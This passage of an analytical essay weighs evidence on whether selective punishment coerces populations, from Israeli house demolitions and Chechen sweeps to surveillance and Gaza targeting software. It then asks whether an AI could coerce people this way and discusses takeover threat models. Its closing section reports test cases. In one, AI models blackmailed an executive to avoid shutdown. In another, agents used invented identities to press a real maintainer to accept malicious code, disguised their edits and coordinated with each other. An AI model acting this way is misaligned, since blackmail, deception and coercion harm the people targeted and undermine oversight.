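| Effect of one house | −5.9% | +5.1% (without Rafah) |

Per house, punitive demolitions did about as much good as precautionary ones did harm. The headline percentages, −11.7 for punitive demolitions and +48.7 for precautionary ones, differ in size mostly because each is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase. That increase is about two houses for punitive demolitions and about eight for precautionary ones.

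The effect of punitive demolitions was clear in the first month and then faded towards zero, and demolitions elsewhere in the region made no detectable difference. The effect was also small in absolute terms. The average district produced an attacker about once every seven months. At that rate, a 5.9% reduction for one month means the army had to demolish more than 100 houses, with about 700 residents, to prevent one attack. The true number may be lower, because the army demolished the most houses in the districts that produced the most attackers.

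Benmelech and colleagues argue that the timing of punitive demolitions was close to random. Only 20 of the 628 came straight after an attack. The timing of the others depended mostly on how long the army took to decide that a suspect mattered and to get permission from the Supreme Court. The estimate barely changed when they dropped the places and months in which the army had demolished a house in direct retaliation.

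They adjusted for time by year, however, which leaves room for error in 2002, when attackers were most numerous. The government officially renewed the policy only at the end of July, so if attacks were already subsiding by the autumn for other reasons, the decline could be mistaken for an effect of the demolitions. Allowing each district its own steady trend hardly changed the result, but that adjustment does not account for a wave of attacks that rises and falls within a year.

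The evidence on precautionary demolitions is much thinner. In 2004 and 2005, only 28 attackers came from all the districts combined, and all but 25 of the 1,172 demolitions were in the Gaza Strip. About half were in Rafah, a town on the Egyptian border that Benmelech and colleagues left out of their main estimate as an outlier. With Rafah included, the estimated effect of demolishing one house drops from about 5% to under 2% and could easily be zero. When they analysed towns and villages instead of districts, the effect fell just short of statistical significance even without Rafah. The backlash is plausible, but it needs confirmation from elsewhere because the result depends on leaving out the hardest-hit town.

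The study also leaves out shootings and other attacks, because the home districts of attackers who escaped are unknown. Benmelech and colleagues accept that demolitions might have increased these attacks. They conclude that such measures had only a limited effect and that the suicide campaign began and ended for mainly political reasons. In *Do Israeli Policies Deter Violence?* (2021), an interview for IGCC, a University of California research institute, Klor said the evidence on whether demolitions and retaliation work was mixed.

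### Punishing the family

Whether punitive demolition is selective is open to dispute. B'Tselem, the Israeli human-rights group whose records Benmelech and colleagues used, points out in *Home Demolition as Collective Punishment* that the policy by definition harms people whom nobody suspects of anything, and that the attacker has almost always left the house already. The army chose the house because of what one person did, but his relatives lost their home. Under Kalyvas's definitions, belonging to a family is a shared trait, like belonging to a village or an ethnic group.

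Freedman and Klor (2022), in *When Deterrence Backfires*, asked whether Palestinians themselves saw a difference. Freedman and Klor think people generally knew why the army had demolished a house, because the law required it to warn the owners and give a reason, and most owners appealed to the Supreme Court. They used 25 opinion polls of about 1,200 Palestinians each, taken from November 2000 onward. Most of the polls included questions about which faction the respondent supported and whether peace negotiations with Israel should continue. They treated support for negotiations and support for Fatah, the more moderate of the main factions, as signs of moderation, and checked whether opinion in a district changed after the army demolished houses there.

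Palestinian opinion did not change after punitive demolitions, but it became more radical after precautionary ones. Suicide attacks also fell for a few weeks after punitive demolitions. Together, these findings suggest that punitive demolitions produced some compliance without changing support.

Freedman and Klor also estimated that Israeli deaths rose where precautionary demolitions had radicalised opinion. They used the demolitions as an instrument for opinion, which is valid only if demolitions led to attacks solely by changing opinion. That is doubtful because the army often cleared houses where fighting was already under way, and families who had lost their homes may have had other reasons to help the fighters. The evidence that demolitions changed opinion is therefore more convincing than the evidence that opinion led to attacks.

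Hatz (2020), in *Selective or collective?*, asked Palestinians whether they had experienced house demolition, how they thought the army chose the houses and what they thought about the conflict. Those who saw demolition as indiscriminate were more opposed to compromise. People who already opposed compromise may have been more likely to call the policy indiscriminate, so the survey cannot show which attitude came first.

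Families may have a kind of influence that villages lack. According to The New Republic, Udi Shani, the general who led an Israeli military committee on house demolitions, said that most of the professional staff favoured keeping the policy because they had seen families turn in relatives who planned attacks. The committee opposed it anyway, partly for moral and public relations reasons. Such anecdotes do not show how often this happened, but they fit the condition under which a group gains by confronting its own fighters. Parents can argue with a son, or report him, at less risk than a village faces in confronting an armed band, and they know that the house is safe if he gives up the plan.

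### Sweeps by Chechen and by Russian units

*Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?* (Lyall 2010) compares sweeps in Chechnya by Russian troops and by Chechen units loyal to Moscow between 2000 and 2005. Insurgent attacks fell by about 40% after Chechen sweeps relative to similar sweeps by Russians alone.

The Chechen units knew more about the people they were searching than Russian soldiers did. *Ethnic identity and insurgent violence*, a research summary on the political science website Good Authority, describes units of several hundred men who spent three to five days on a sweep. They could identify insurgents through their local networks, and villagers were more likely to believe their threats than those of Russian soldiers. The Chechen units' threats typically included kidnapping and torturing a suspect's relatives if he did not stop fighting.

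The Chechen units therefore acted more like the Israeli army carrying out punitive demolitions than like a court. They used precise information to choose whose family to threaten, but their victims could include relatives who had done nothing. Both practices visibly link one person's conduct to the harm done to people close to him, and that link may matter more to deterrence than whether the victims are guilty.

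The 40% is a difference between two kinds of sweep, so it cannot show whether either kind reduced attacks compared with no sweep, and it cannot be compared with Lyall's estimate for shelling. Commanders also decided where to send each unit. If they sent Chechen units to places where those units had relatives or allies, the insurgents there may have been easier to suppress regardless of who did the sweeping. Matching similar operations corrects for this bias only to the extent that the records show what made those places different.

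Even if the Chechen units caused the whole difference, they differed from the Russian units in several ways. They had better information, their threats were more believable, and some of their men may have stayed in the area afterwards. They may also have been better at reassuring people, since an insurgent who considered giving up had more reason to trust a promise from a neighbour's cousin than from a Russian conscript. A comparison of attack counts cannot separate the effect of that trust from the effect of fear.

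### Drones over Pakistan

The American drone programme in Pakistan combined accurate weapons with long surveillance. Mir and Moore estimated its effect in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (2019), using details of American and Pakistani cooperation and the locations of violent incidents. In the year before the programme began, the area it later covered had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. They associate the programme with 9 to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month, a drop of roughly half or more in both.

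They attribute much of this to fear of the drones rather than to the damage from the strikes. Insurgents who believed the Americans were tracking them moved less, communicated less and trusted one another less. This mechanism differs from the one in the risk model because it made fighters less able to attack, whether or not anyone decided to obey. The programme seems to have met the conditions of information and reach without offering assurance, since a man who feared he was on the target list had no obvious way to get off it.

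Other studies of the strikes have reached mixed conclusions. Johnston and Sarbahi, cited by Benmelech and colleagues, linked strikes on senior al-Qaeda leaders in Pakistan to less terrorism. Mahmood and Jetter (2023) found that violence rose briefly after strikes. These findings need not conflict. Mir and Moore estimated the effect of the whole programme, including months of surveillance without strikes, and revenge attacks could rise briefly after one strike even if the period was calmer overall. The studies do disagree about whether another strike would have helped, which is what a commander would want to know.

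Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* notes that researchers are divided over whether strikes weaken militants or only scatter the violence and win the militants public support. It reports that American drone strikes have killed at least hundreds of civilians since 2001, some because of genuine errors and others because targeting rules at times put less weight on avoiding civilian deaths. The strikes also caused large jumps in communication, which probably spread news of them quickly and widely. People who heard the news would have learned that someone had died, but not necessarily why the Americans had targeted him.

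### How precise punishment comes to look random

A perpetrator that relies on informers will receive false accusations, because some informers are mistaken and others, as Kalyvas describes, denounce neighbours to settle private quarrels. Even a low rate of false accusation can produce more innocent victims than guilty ones, because most people are innocent.

In a hypothetical village of 1,000 people, 20 secretly help the rebels. Over a year, informers name 10 of these helpers and 2% of the other 980 residents, or about 20 innocent people. If the army harms everyone named, about two thirds of its victims will be innocent. But the helpers may have warnings and hiding places, while the innocent people see no reason to hide. If the army therefore catches only one in five of the named helpers but nine in ten of the named innocent people, its victims will be 2 helpers and about 18 innocent people.

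An army can be selective enough to deter people from helping the rebels even when nine in ten of its victims are innocent. If helpers run a 10% risk from the army and everyone else runs about 2%, helping is the more dangerous choice. Complying with the army remains safer by about 3 points even if the rebels punish 5% of those who comply.

But villagers cannot see these rates. They see 20 victims and probably don't know which two had secretly helped the rebels. Many will reasonably conclude that the army picks people at random, and will act as they would under indiscriminate violence. An army that announces its reasons may persuade some of them otherwise, as the Israeli requirement to justify each demolition seems to have done. But secret evidence from an informer or an intercepted call is hard to announce without exposing its source. Armies often cannot check afterwards whether they punished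 the right people. Even the corrected Phoenix records do not show how many victims were innocent.

Selective killing can also fail to reduce attacks. The Israeli army chose its assassination targets carefully during the second intifada, yet Benmelech and colleagues found no clear effect of these killings on suicide attacks. Their averages imply that the operations killed about 190 intended targets and 116 other people, so neighbours often saw others killed as well as the targets. Palestinian factions also deliberately attacked soon after assassinations. Zussman and Zussman, cited by Benmelech and colleagues, used stock market data to show that investors expected more violence after Israel killed a political leader and less after it killed a military one. Killing a well-known politician was clearly not random, and it probably provoked retaliation because so many people knew and valued the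 victim.

### Selectivity or control

A government with firm control of an area can get information, make arrests and punish individuals. That control also keeps rebels out, protects people who cooperate and makes attacks difficult. Places where a government uses selective violence will therefore tend to have fewer attacks, even if the punishment does nothing to prevent them.

The risk model shows how easily the two can be confused. The left-hand column of the table repeats the two results from the worked example. In the right-hand column, the government has shut the rebels out, so they can do neither.

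| Risk difference, in percentage points | Rebels can protect and punish | Rebels shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate violence | −10 | 0 |
| Selective violence | +4 | +19 |

In this invented example, a researcher who compared a contested area under shelling (−10) with a secure area under selective policing (+19) might credit selectivity with the whole 29-point difference. But selectivity alone adds 14 points where the rebels are active, and control alone adds 10 points even if the government keeps punishing people at random. Real comparisons can go wrong in the same way.

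The Israeli army needed accurate intelligence and some territorial control to carry out a punitive demolition, because soldiers had to enter a Palestinian city and keep the surrounding streets clear. The same conditions let it make arrests. Benmelech and colleagues could not adjust for arrests, because the records do not show where they happened. Research they cite by Kaplan and colleagues links arrests to fewer suicide attacks and assassinations to more. If arrests and punitive demolitions rose together in a district, arrests may have caused some of the reduction in suicide attacks that Benmelech and colleagues attribute to demolitions.

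Assassinations, by contrast, were a last resort where the army lacked control, and it used fewer of them where it demolished more houses. Both practices relied on information about a particular person. Fewer attacks followed demolitions, which required control, while assassinations had no clear effect. Control could explain this difference, but so could the harm to bystanders and the retaliation that assassinations brought.

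The results of the Chechen units and the drone programme may also have causes other than the choice of victims. The Chechen sweeps brought local knowledge and local men along with more precise threats, and the drones came with surveillance and cooperation from Pakistan's government. Zhukov finds that states with many secret police agencies needed less violence to suppress resistance, but this could reflect the strength of those states rather than their choice of victims.

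To separate the effect of selective punishment from the effect of control, researchers would need places where control stayed the same while the amount of selective punishment changed for unrelated reasons. The closest case is Israel, where legal delays affected when houses were demolished. If a court finished a case in March rather than May, the army's control of the district was probably much the same in both months, so a drop in attackers after the demolition would be due to the punishment. Benmelech and colleagues found a drop of about 6% for each house, lasting about a month. This is some evidence that punishing chosen families deters attacks where an army already has control, but it leaves open whether selective punishment can work where control is missing, which is where armies have most often turned to indiscriminate violence.

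## Whether an AI that chose its targets precisely would obtain more compliance

Armies shelled whole villages largely because they did not know which villagers had helped the rebels. A capable AI system with access to phone records, messages and cameras might know, and might not need anyone to tell it. The argument that such a system would succeed where armies failed goes roughly like this:

1. People obey when a perpetrator punishes those who resist and spares the rest.
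2. Past perpetrators mostly failed to do this because they knew too little about individuals.
3. An AI would know far more.
4. An AI that wanted to coerce a population would therefore obtain compliance more reliably than armies and governments have.

The first three claims alone do not show that an AI that chose its targets precisely would obtain more compliance, because selective punishment requires more than knowing who resisted. Better information may do little to convince everyone else that obeying will keep them safe. The evidence for the first claim is also modest, since even Israel's punitive house demolitions had only a small effect that soon faded.

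### What an accurate detector would do

Suppose 100,000 people live under such a system and 1,000 of them resist. The system correctly flags 95% of the resisters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If the perpetrator punishes everyone flagged, it punishes 950 resisters and 4,950 people who did nothing. The table compares this with a system that wrongly flags only 0.1% of non-resisters.

| | 5% false flags | 0.1% false flags |
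|---|---|---|
| Resisters punished | 950 | 950 |
| Others punished | 4,950 | 99 |
| Share of victims who are innocent | 84% | 9% |
| Risk for a person who resists | 95% | 95% |
| Risk for a person who does not | 5% | 0.1% |
| Risk difference with active rebels, in points | +37.5 | +42.4 |

The last row uses the risk model from the villager's example and assumes that the rebels halve the danger for their members and punish 5% of those who comply. Even the cruder system makes obeying much safer than joining the rebels. Cutting false flags fifty-fold adds only about 5 points to the difference, because most of the incentive comes from catching nearly every resister.

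That incentive works only if people know the risks, and, as in the village where informers named the suspects, they would see only who was punished. Under the cruder system, the families of 4,950 victims know that their relative did nothing, and neighbours who talked to each other would get the impression that obeying makes little difference. Under the better system, about one victim in eleven is innocent, so the same talk would give people a much more accurate idea of the risks. The improvement therefore changes what people believe far more than it changes the danger they are in.

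As punishment deters more resisters, a larger share of the people punished are innocent. Suppose that it frightens nine tenths of the resisters into obeying, reducing their number from 1,000 to 100. The cruder system now punishes 95 resisters and 4,995 other people, so 98% of its victims are innocent. Even if a system wrongly flagged only 0.1% of non-resisters, about half of its victims would be innocent. A perpetrator whose threats worked would therefore look increasingly arbitrary unless its detector kept improving or it stopped punishing people on the basis of the detector alone.

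The example also assumes that mistakes fall on people at random, but a system that learns from data is more likely to make the same mistake about the same kind of person. If it flagged people for having a relative in the resistance, the 4,950 innocent victims might all be relatives of resisters. For them the violence would be indiscriminate, because nothing they did would reduce their risk, while everyone else would be almost perfectly safe. The relatives would also have the easiest route to the rebels.

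### What governments have done with better information

Nobody has observed an AI coercing a population, but some governments have quickly acquired much better information about their citizens. The political scientist Xu Xu studied China's Golden Shield Project, a police system whose first phase linked population databases, internet monitoring and identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. If a blacklisted petitioner books a train to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. A later phase added street cameras.

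People hide their opinions from a government that might punish them, so dictators cannot easily tell determined opponents from the mildly discontented. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt* that dictators therefore buy off everyone with public services. Once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, the government can save money by jailing them and spending less on everybody else.

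Chinese counties received the systems at different times, which let Xu use difference-in-differences. Counties that had the first phase early later spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security than the others, depending on the method, and their welfare spending grew more slowly. In the counties that piloted the cameras, the police detained about 0.1 more political activists per county per year, compared with an average of 0.13, so detentions nearly doubled. The increase remained when Xu left out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, although one of his two methods then gave an estimate half as large.

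These figures support the claim that a lack of information had held the police back. They do not show that people became more obedient, because Xu measured what the government did, not how citizens responded. Detentions could have risen because the police caught people who had always been active, whether or not anyone else was deterred. By 2017 the camera counties were detaining no more activists than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents or that dissidents may have learned to hide. Fear may also have silenced the remaining dissidents, or other counties may have installed as many cameras. His data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

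Xu also describes a case of precise punishment without violence. In 2004 the Venezuelan government identified several million voters who had tried to remove President Hugo Chávez from office, and circulated the list through the bureaucracy in searchable software. The listed voters' earnings then fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. The government needed no informers to identify them, but because they were listed for something they had already done, they could not escape the penalty by behaving differently.

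#### Syria and Xinjiang

Better information does not guarantee that a perpetrator will be selective. The political scientist Anita Gohdes studied killings by the Syrian government, which could open or close internet access region by region. Her thesis, *Repression in the digital age*, used machine learning to sort more than 60,000 records of killings into targeted and untargeted. In an early summary, Gohdes (2014) reported that about one in four killings was targeted where people had full internet access, and fewer than one in ten where they had none. A later account of her research from the Hertie School describes the same link between internet access and targeted killing.

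The government may have used the internet to find opponents, as Gohdes argues. But it also decided where to cut the connection, and the thesis finds that shutdowns coincided with more killing, especially where the opposition was actively challenging government forces. An army might close the network and shell the streets for the same reason, that it is losing control of the district. Even if online information caused the whole difference in targeting between connected and disconnected regions, three quarters of the killings in fully connected regions were still untargeted.

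From about 2017, the authorities in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, combined dense digital surveillance with the mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Belonging to one of these groups greatly increased a person's danger, whatever the police learned about them individually. Xu accepts that some states use surveillance and targeted arrests alongside mass violence against an ethnic or religious group. A perpetrator that wants to punish a whole group can use precise information to do so more thoroughly.

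#### Being watched, and hiding the punishment

People sometimes change their behavior merely because they think somebody is watching. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models this choice and cites the aftermath of the June 2013 leaks about American online surveillance. Traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects fell at once, although the penalties had not changed. This is evidence that surveillance can make people cautious, but much less is at stake in skipping an article than in joining rebels because one's district is being shelled.

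Other formal models also suggest that technology may favour the ruler. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) considers how technology helps both protesters and police, and concludes that it may strengthen authoritarian control. In *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), better surveillance lets a government reduce people's readiness to revolt by the same amount with less public spending. Both models describe an established state with police, courts and a budget, but an AI trying to take control of a population might have none of these.

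A perpetrator that relies on surveillance also faces a conflict between learning about people and frightening them. Xu notes that citizens learn to hide their views when they see repression, which makes surveillance less informative. Governments therefore have a reason to conceal most repression and publicise a few representative cases. But punishment that nobody sees cannot deter anyone, and people who hear of only a few cases cannot judge the risks.

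Concealment also makes research harder. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) points out that visible repression can fall while total repression rises. If an AI punished people quietly, a researcher who saw little punishment and little resistance might conclude that the population was content.

### Machine-generated target lists in Gaza

The Israeli military's use of data tools in Gaza is the closest existing case of software helping to choose whom an army attacks, though much about it is disputed. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said a system of that name marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. They said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man.

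The IDF (the Israel Defense Forces) rejects this account. It told *The Guardian* that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called the system in question "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its rules require analysts to check every target independently. Human Rights Watch (2024) found evidence that is hard to reconcile with this denial. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology, but could not document when or where the army used such tools during the war. Sylvia (2025) notes that outsiders have had no access to the systems.

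Human Rights Watch describes software that starts with people the army already suspects, looks for characteristics they share, and scores everyone else by how closely they match. Officers reportedly decide how high a score makes a person a target. A lower cutoff adds more real militants and more mistakes to the list, so that choice affects the error rate as much as the quality of the software does. A 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander mentions characteristics that might raise suspicion, including membership of a chat group with a suspect and repeated changes of phone or address. People who flee bombing also change phones and addresses, so the errors would fall on displaced civilians in particular, as they do on the resisters' relatives in the example above.

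*From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that no independent body has audited the 10% figure. If it is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed were mistakes, less than 0.2% of Gaza's population of about two million. By the standard of the example, Lavender would be a good detector. But Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, more than 3% of the population. That total doesn't measure the system's errors, because it includes fighters and people who died in attacks unrelated to Lavender, but it does show that a civilian's danger depended on much more than whether a computer had listed him by mistake.

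Abraham's sources said the army usually attacked the listed men at home, often at night with their families present. Two of them also said early rules allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior operative. The IDF says it assesses each strike individually and does not attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive.

Harming bystanders could cancel the benefit of the better detector, which produces fifty times fewer false flags. In the hypothetical population, the detector flags 1,049 people. If punishing each of them also harms five innocent people nearby, there are 5,245 more victims, and the risk to someone who obeys rises from 0.1% to more than 5%.

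#### More targets instead of less harm

Zhukov's theory treats violence as a substitute for information, so a perpetrator that knows more should need less of it, but accounts of the Gaza war describe an army that found targets faster and attacked more of them. Israel's former military chief said human analysts used to produce 50 targets a year, whereas in the 2021 operation a machine produced 100 in a day. The army said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that precision became a reason to use more force, because each strike could be defended separately. Sylvia also concludes that the army used AI to widen and speed up its targeting rather than refine it.

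Ben Daniel is a severe critic of the war, and the number of targets alone doesn't show what caused the increase. The government wanted a far larger campaign than in 2014, whatever tools the army had. The comparison still matters because the argument about AI tends to rest on the assumption that a perpetrator able to choose its victims precisely would also want to limit their number.

According to intelligence analysts quoted in the press, a second system called The Gospel also listed civilian buildings that the army attacked to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. If they are right, the army used software to choose targets for collective punishment. No study has measured whether the lists made Gazans more willing to do what Israel demanded, and the ground invasion and mass displacement would make the effect very hard to isolate. Gaza therefore provides evidence about the speed and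 accuracy of such systems, but not about compliance.

### What would be different for an AI

Using data such as phone records instead of informers would remove some difficulties. Informers may accuse people out of grudges, they need protection, and a state may need many of them. East Germany's secret police had one collaborator for every 80 to 160 inhabitants, counting part-time informers.

Yet a perpetrator that relies on data has to control the network, much as an army has to control the village. Human Rights Watch notes that power loss and damage to the phone system in Gaza made location data less accurate, and that people in an emergency swap phones and numbers. An AI would probably know least about places where fighting had cut the power or people had stopped carrying phones.

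Rulers also depend on people to carry out punishments, and those people sometimes refuse. The United States Institute of Peace (2021) warns that digital tools give protesters fewer chances to win over a regime's loyalists. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that if AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, a small group could seize power without the cooperation of the many people whose refusal has stopped coups before.

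An AI acting for itself would gain the same advantage only if machines could do the physical work. Until then, it would need human enforcers, and if it controlled them by threats, it would have to convince them, too, that obeying would keep them safe.

#### Whether anyone would believe its promises

In the risk model, with 95% detection, 5% false flags and rebels who halve the danger for their members, obeying is safer only if a person is at least 58% sure that the AI will keep its promise. Cutting false flags to 0.1% lowers this threshold only to 55%. The threshold for the weaker perpetrator in the earlier example was 79%, so good detection helps, but the rebels' protection still keeps the threshold above 50%. If the rebels could protect nobody, it would be about 6%.

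An AI might struggle to earn this trust because it would not share its subjects' needs, and they might have no idea what it would want next. Pauly's problem of several coercers would return if several AI systems, or several copies of one system, made demands. If an actor can abandon its identity and return under another name, its promise to spare those who comply is worthless, because breaking it would not damage the actor's reputation. A system that stores everything could also punish people years later for something they did before they gave in.

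However, an AI might apply a published rule the same way every time, whereas soldiers take revenge for dead friends and commanders lose control of their troops. The AI would deal with so many people that they could soon see whether it kept its word. If it did, they might trust its promises more than a militia's. This seems possible, but the AI would have to deliberately limit its own choices, which its superior power would let it avoid.

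#### An outsider with rivals

Afghan men blamed foreign forces much more than the Taliban for similar harm, and Chechen villagers were more likely to believe threats from Chechen units than from Russian soldiers. An AI belongs to no ethnic group, so people might react to harm from it as they do to harm from outsiders. It might avoid some of that reaction by acting through human allies who keep their own loyalties. Human Rights Watch notes that people who use automated systems tend to trust them too much, partly because machines seem more neutral than humans. Victims could conceivably see an AI as more neutral too, though no research on coercion has tested this.

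Compliance probably depends more on whether anyone could shelter those who refuse than on how people see the AI. A rival state, or another AI system working for one, could warn people that they had been flagged and help them hide. If that removed nine tenths of the danger, joining the rival would carry a 9.5% risk even if the coercive system caught 95% of unprotected resisters. Obeying would carry a 10% risk, half of it from the rival, so joining would be slightly safer despite the near-perfect detection. An AI that had already eliminated its rivals would not have this problem, but much of the obedience would then come from its control rather than its precision, as it does for a government with secure territory.

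### Whether an AI would bother with threats

Threats are only one way to get people to do things, and may not be the most efficient. Payment gives people a reason to come forward, so the payer doesn't have to find those who refuse. Xu points out that promises can also be broken when bribes are used, since a dictator can stop paying once the danger has passed and a bribed opponent can mobilise again later. But the payer can pay in advance, whereas a promise not to punish has to hold for as long as the threat lasts. Persuasion needs no promise. Payment and persuasion also avoid the kind of hostility that outlasted Soviet repression in Ukraine.

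Writers on AI takeover disagree mainly about how long an AI would need people. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* lists blackmail and other threats among the ways AI systems might recruit human allies, along with manipulation and sincere promises of better treatment. On this view, an AI would coerce useful individuals during a struggle for power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin* (also 2022), expects a sufficiently capable AI to kill everyone quickly and without warning. If he is right, no population would be left to coerce, and the research on civil war would have little relevance. Neither essay examines whether selective punishment would keep millions of people obedient. That question would matter to Karnofsky's case if the AI needed human labour for years, but not if it needed only a few collaborators for a short time.

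An AI that depended on many people for a long time would be more like past rulers and vulnerable in similar ways. People whose work it needed could do it slowly or badly without joining a rival, and a detector built to find rebels might miss them.

### Threats and pressure by AI systems so far

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic placed models from several developers in a fictional company, where they could read and send email. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways of avoiding the shutdown, and said that it had seen no such behaviour in real use. Because the executive was fictional, the tests could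 not show whether a real person would have given in.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge with open internet access and the developers' protective filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by seven models. In ten of them, agents (models that work through a task by themselves) acted outside the test against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

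In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and some later agents found and used what it had left.

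The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI says that nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and that its own choices contributed to the behaviour, since the instructions in some runs wrongly implied that the agent could not solve the challenge within its limits. According to the technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. When AISI published its account, it was still analysing the incident and planned an independent review by the research organisation METR.

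These cases show that current models sometimes use blackmail or deception to complete a task or protect themselves, at least under test conditions. The AISI agent pressured the maintainer through deception, and AISI's description does not mention any threat of harm. The agent's readiness to change identities matters for assurance, because nobody could rely on a promise from an account that might vanish the next day.

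Both cases are very far from governing a population, which would require an AI to detect resistance among thousands of people, punish resisters repeatedly where rivals might hide them, and persuade everyone else for years that obedience was safe. The models in Anthropic's tests threatened to reveal one secret about one fictional man. AISI's agents were active for about three days, and staff stopped them within roughly an hour of discovering what they were doing. The maintainer could refuse because the agent had no way to punish him.
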